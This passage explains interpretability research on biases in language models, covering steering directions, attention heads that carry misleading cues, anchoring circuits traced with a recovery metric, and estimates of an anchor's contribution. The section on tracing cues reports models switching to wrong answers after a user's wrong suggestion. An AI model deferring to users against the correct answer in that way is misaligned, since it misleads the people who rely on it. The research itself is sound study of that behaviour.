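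The effect of steering sometimes depends more on the direction used. In experiments on other behaviours, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.124 for learned directions and 0.001 for random ones of the same size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports mixed results. In a Llama model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions had effects of at most 0.085. In a Qwen model, three comparison directions had larger effects than the intended one. Researchers therefore need to repeat the comparison with other directions for each model and behaviour.

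### Tracing a cue to the answer

Gupta and colleagues found stronger evidence that particular parts of a model cause a shift. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. When a cue had made a model switch to a wrong answer, they replaced the output of eight heads with what those heads had produced without the cue. In three models, this restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers, while random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. The same heads worked for four kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. This suggests a fairly stable tendency, at least on multiple-choice questions, since the heads contributed only modestly when models answered in their own words.

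Owusu and colleagues traced anchoring through the connections between the model's components. Their control prompts replaced the anchor with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens, so the extra text alone could not explain the effect. For each prompt, they calculated m, the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the anchor, then ranked the connections by how much they seemed to affect m.

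To test the ranking, they ran the control prompt but replaced the activity in all except the top connections with activity from the anchored prompt. The share of the anchor's effect that those connections accounted for is

recovery = (m with top connections kept − m with anchor) / (m without anchor − m with anchor)

If m is 3 without the anchor and 1 with it, and keeping the top connections gives 2.8, recovery is 0.9, because 2.8 is 90% of the way from 1 to 3. Across sets of different sizes, recovery averaged 0.915 to 0.971 for the best ranking method and about 0.25 to 0.33 for random connections.

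Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their top connections, and connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. So the effect is not limited to a few numbers, but it could still depend on the wording, since every anchor appeared in a similar sentence about a slot machine.

Connections found in a tuned model did not always work in its pretrained version. With the top 5% of connections, recovery for low anchors in the pretrained Qwen model was 0.917 when the connections were ranked using that model and 0.291 when they were ranked using the tuned model. An explanation of how one version produces a bias may therefore not hold after further training.

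### When the anchor contributes less

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, estimated the anchor's contribution without looking inside the models. The method splits a prompt into four parts: an opening sentence, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo calculated how much adding the anchor changed an answer's log probability for each of the eight ways to include or leave out the other three parts, then averaged the eight changes. The anchor's overall contribution is the mean of these averages over all answers from 0% to 100%.

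Six small models each received ten pairs of prompts, with a low anchor in one prompt and a high anchor in the other. The high anchor led to the higher estimate in 58 of the 60 pairs, but in 19 of those 58 it contributed less than the low anchor. With GPT-Neo, the high anchor raised the estimate by 4 to 11 percentage points in all ten pairs but contributed less than the low anchor in eight of them.

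This is possible because an estimate depends on how probable the answers are relative to each other, while the contribution is the average change across all answers. Suppose a model considers 20% and 60% equally likely answers. A low anchor adds 1 to the log probability of both answers, and a high anchor adds 1 only to that of the 60% answer. The average contribution is 1 for the low anchor and 0.5 for the high one, but the average estimate is 40% with the low anchor and about 49% with the high one. A smaller contribution therefore does not show that something other than the anchor caused the shift.

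### Why the norm has to come from outside the model

Internal evidence can strengthen the result of a paired-prompt test. If changing a few of the model's components removes the shift in its answers across several kinds of cue, and changing randomly chosen components does not, the shift is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt's wording. But testers who know how a cue affects the answer still need other grounds to judge whether the model should have used it.

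The heads that carry a user's wrong suggestion may also carry an expert's correct one, and switching them off could make a model ignore both. A number from a slot machine may also take the same path through a model as one from a reliable reference book. The Gupta and Owusu teams could identify harmful shifts because their questions had answer keys. Choices like the disease problem have no answer key, so even a complete account of how the words "400 people will die" lead a model to take the gamble would not show whether both descriptions should get the same answer.
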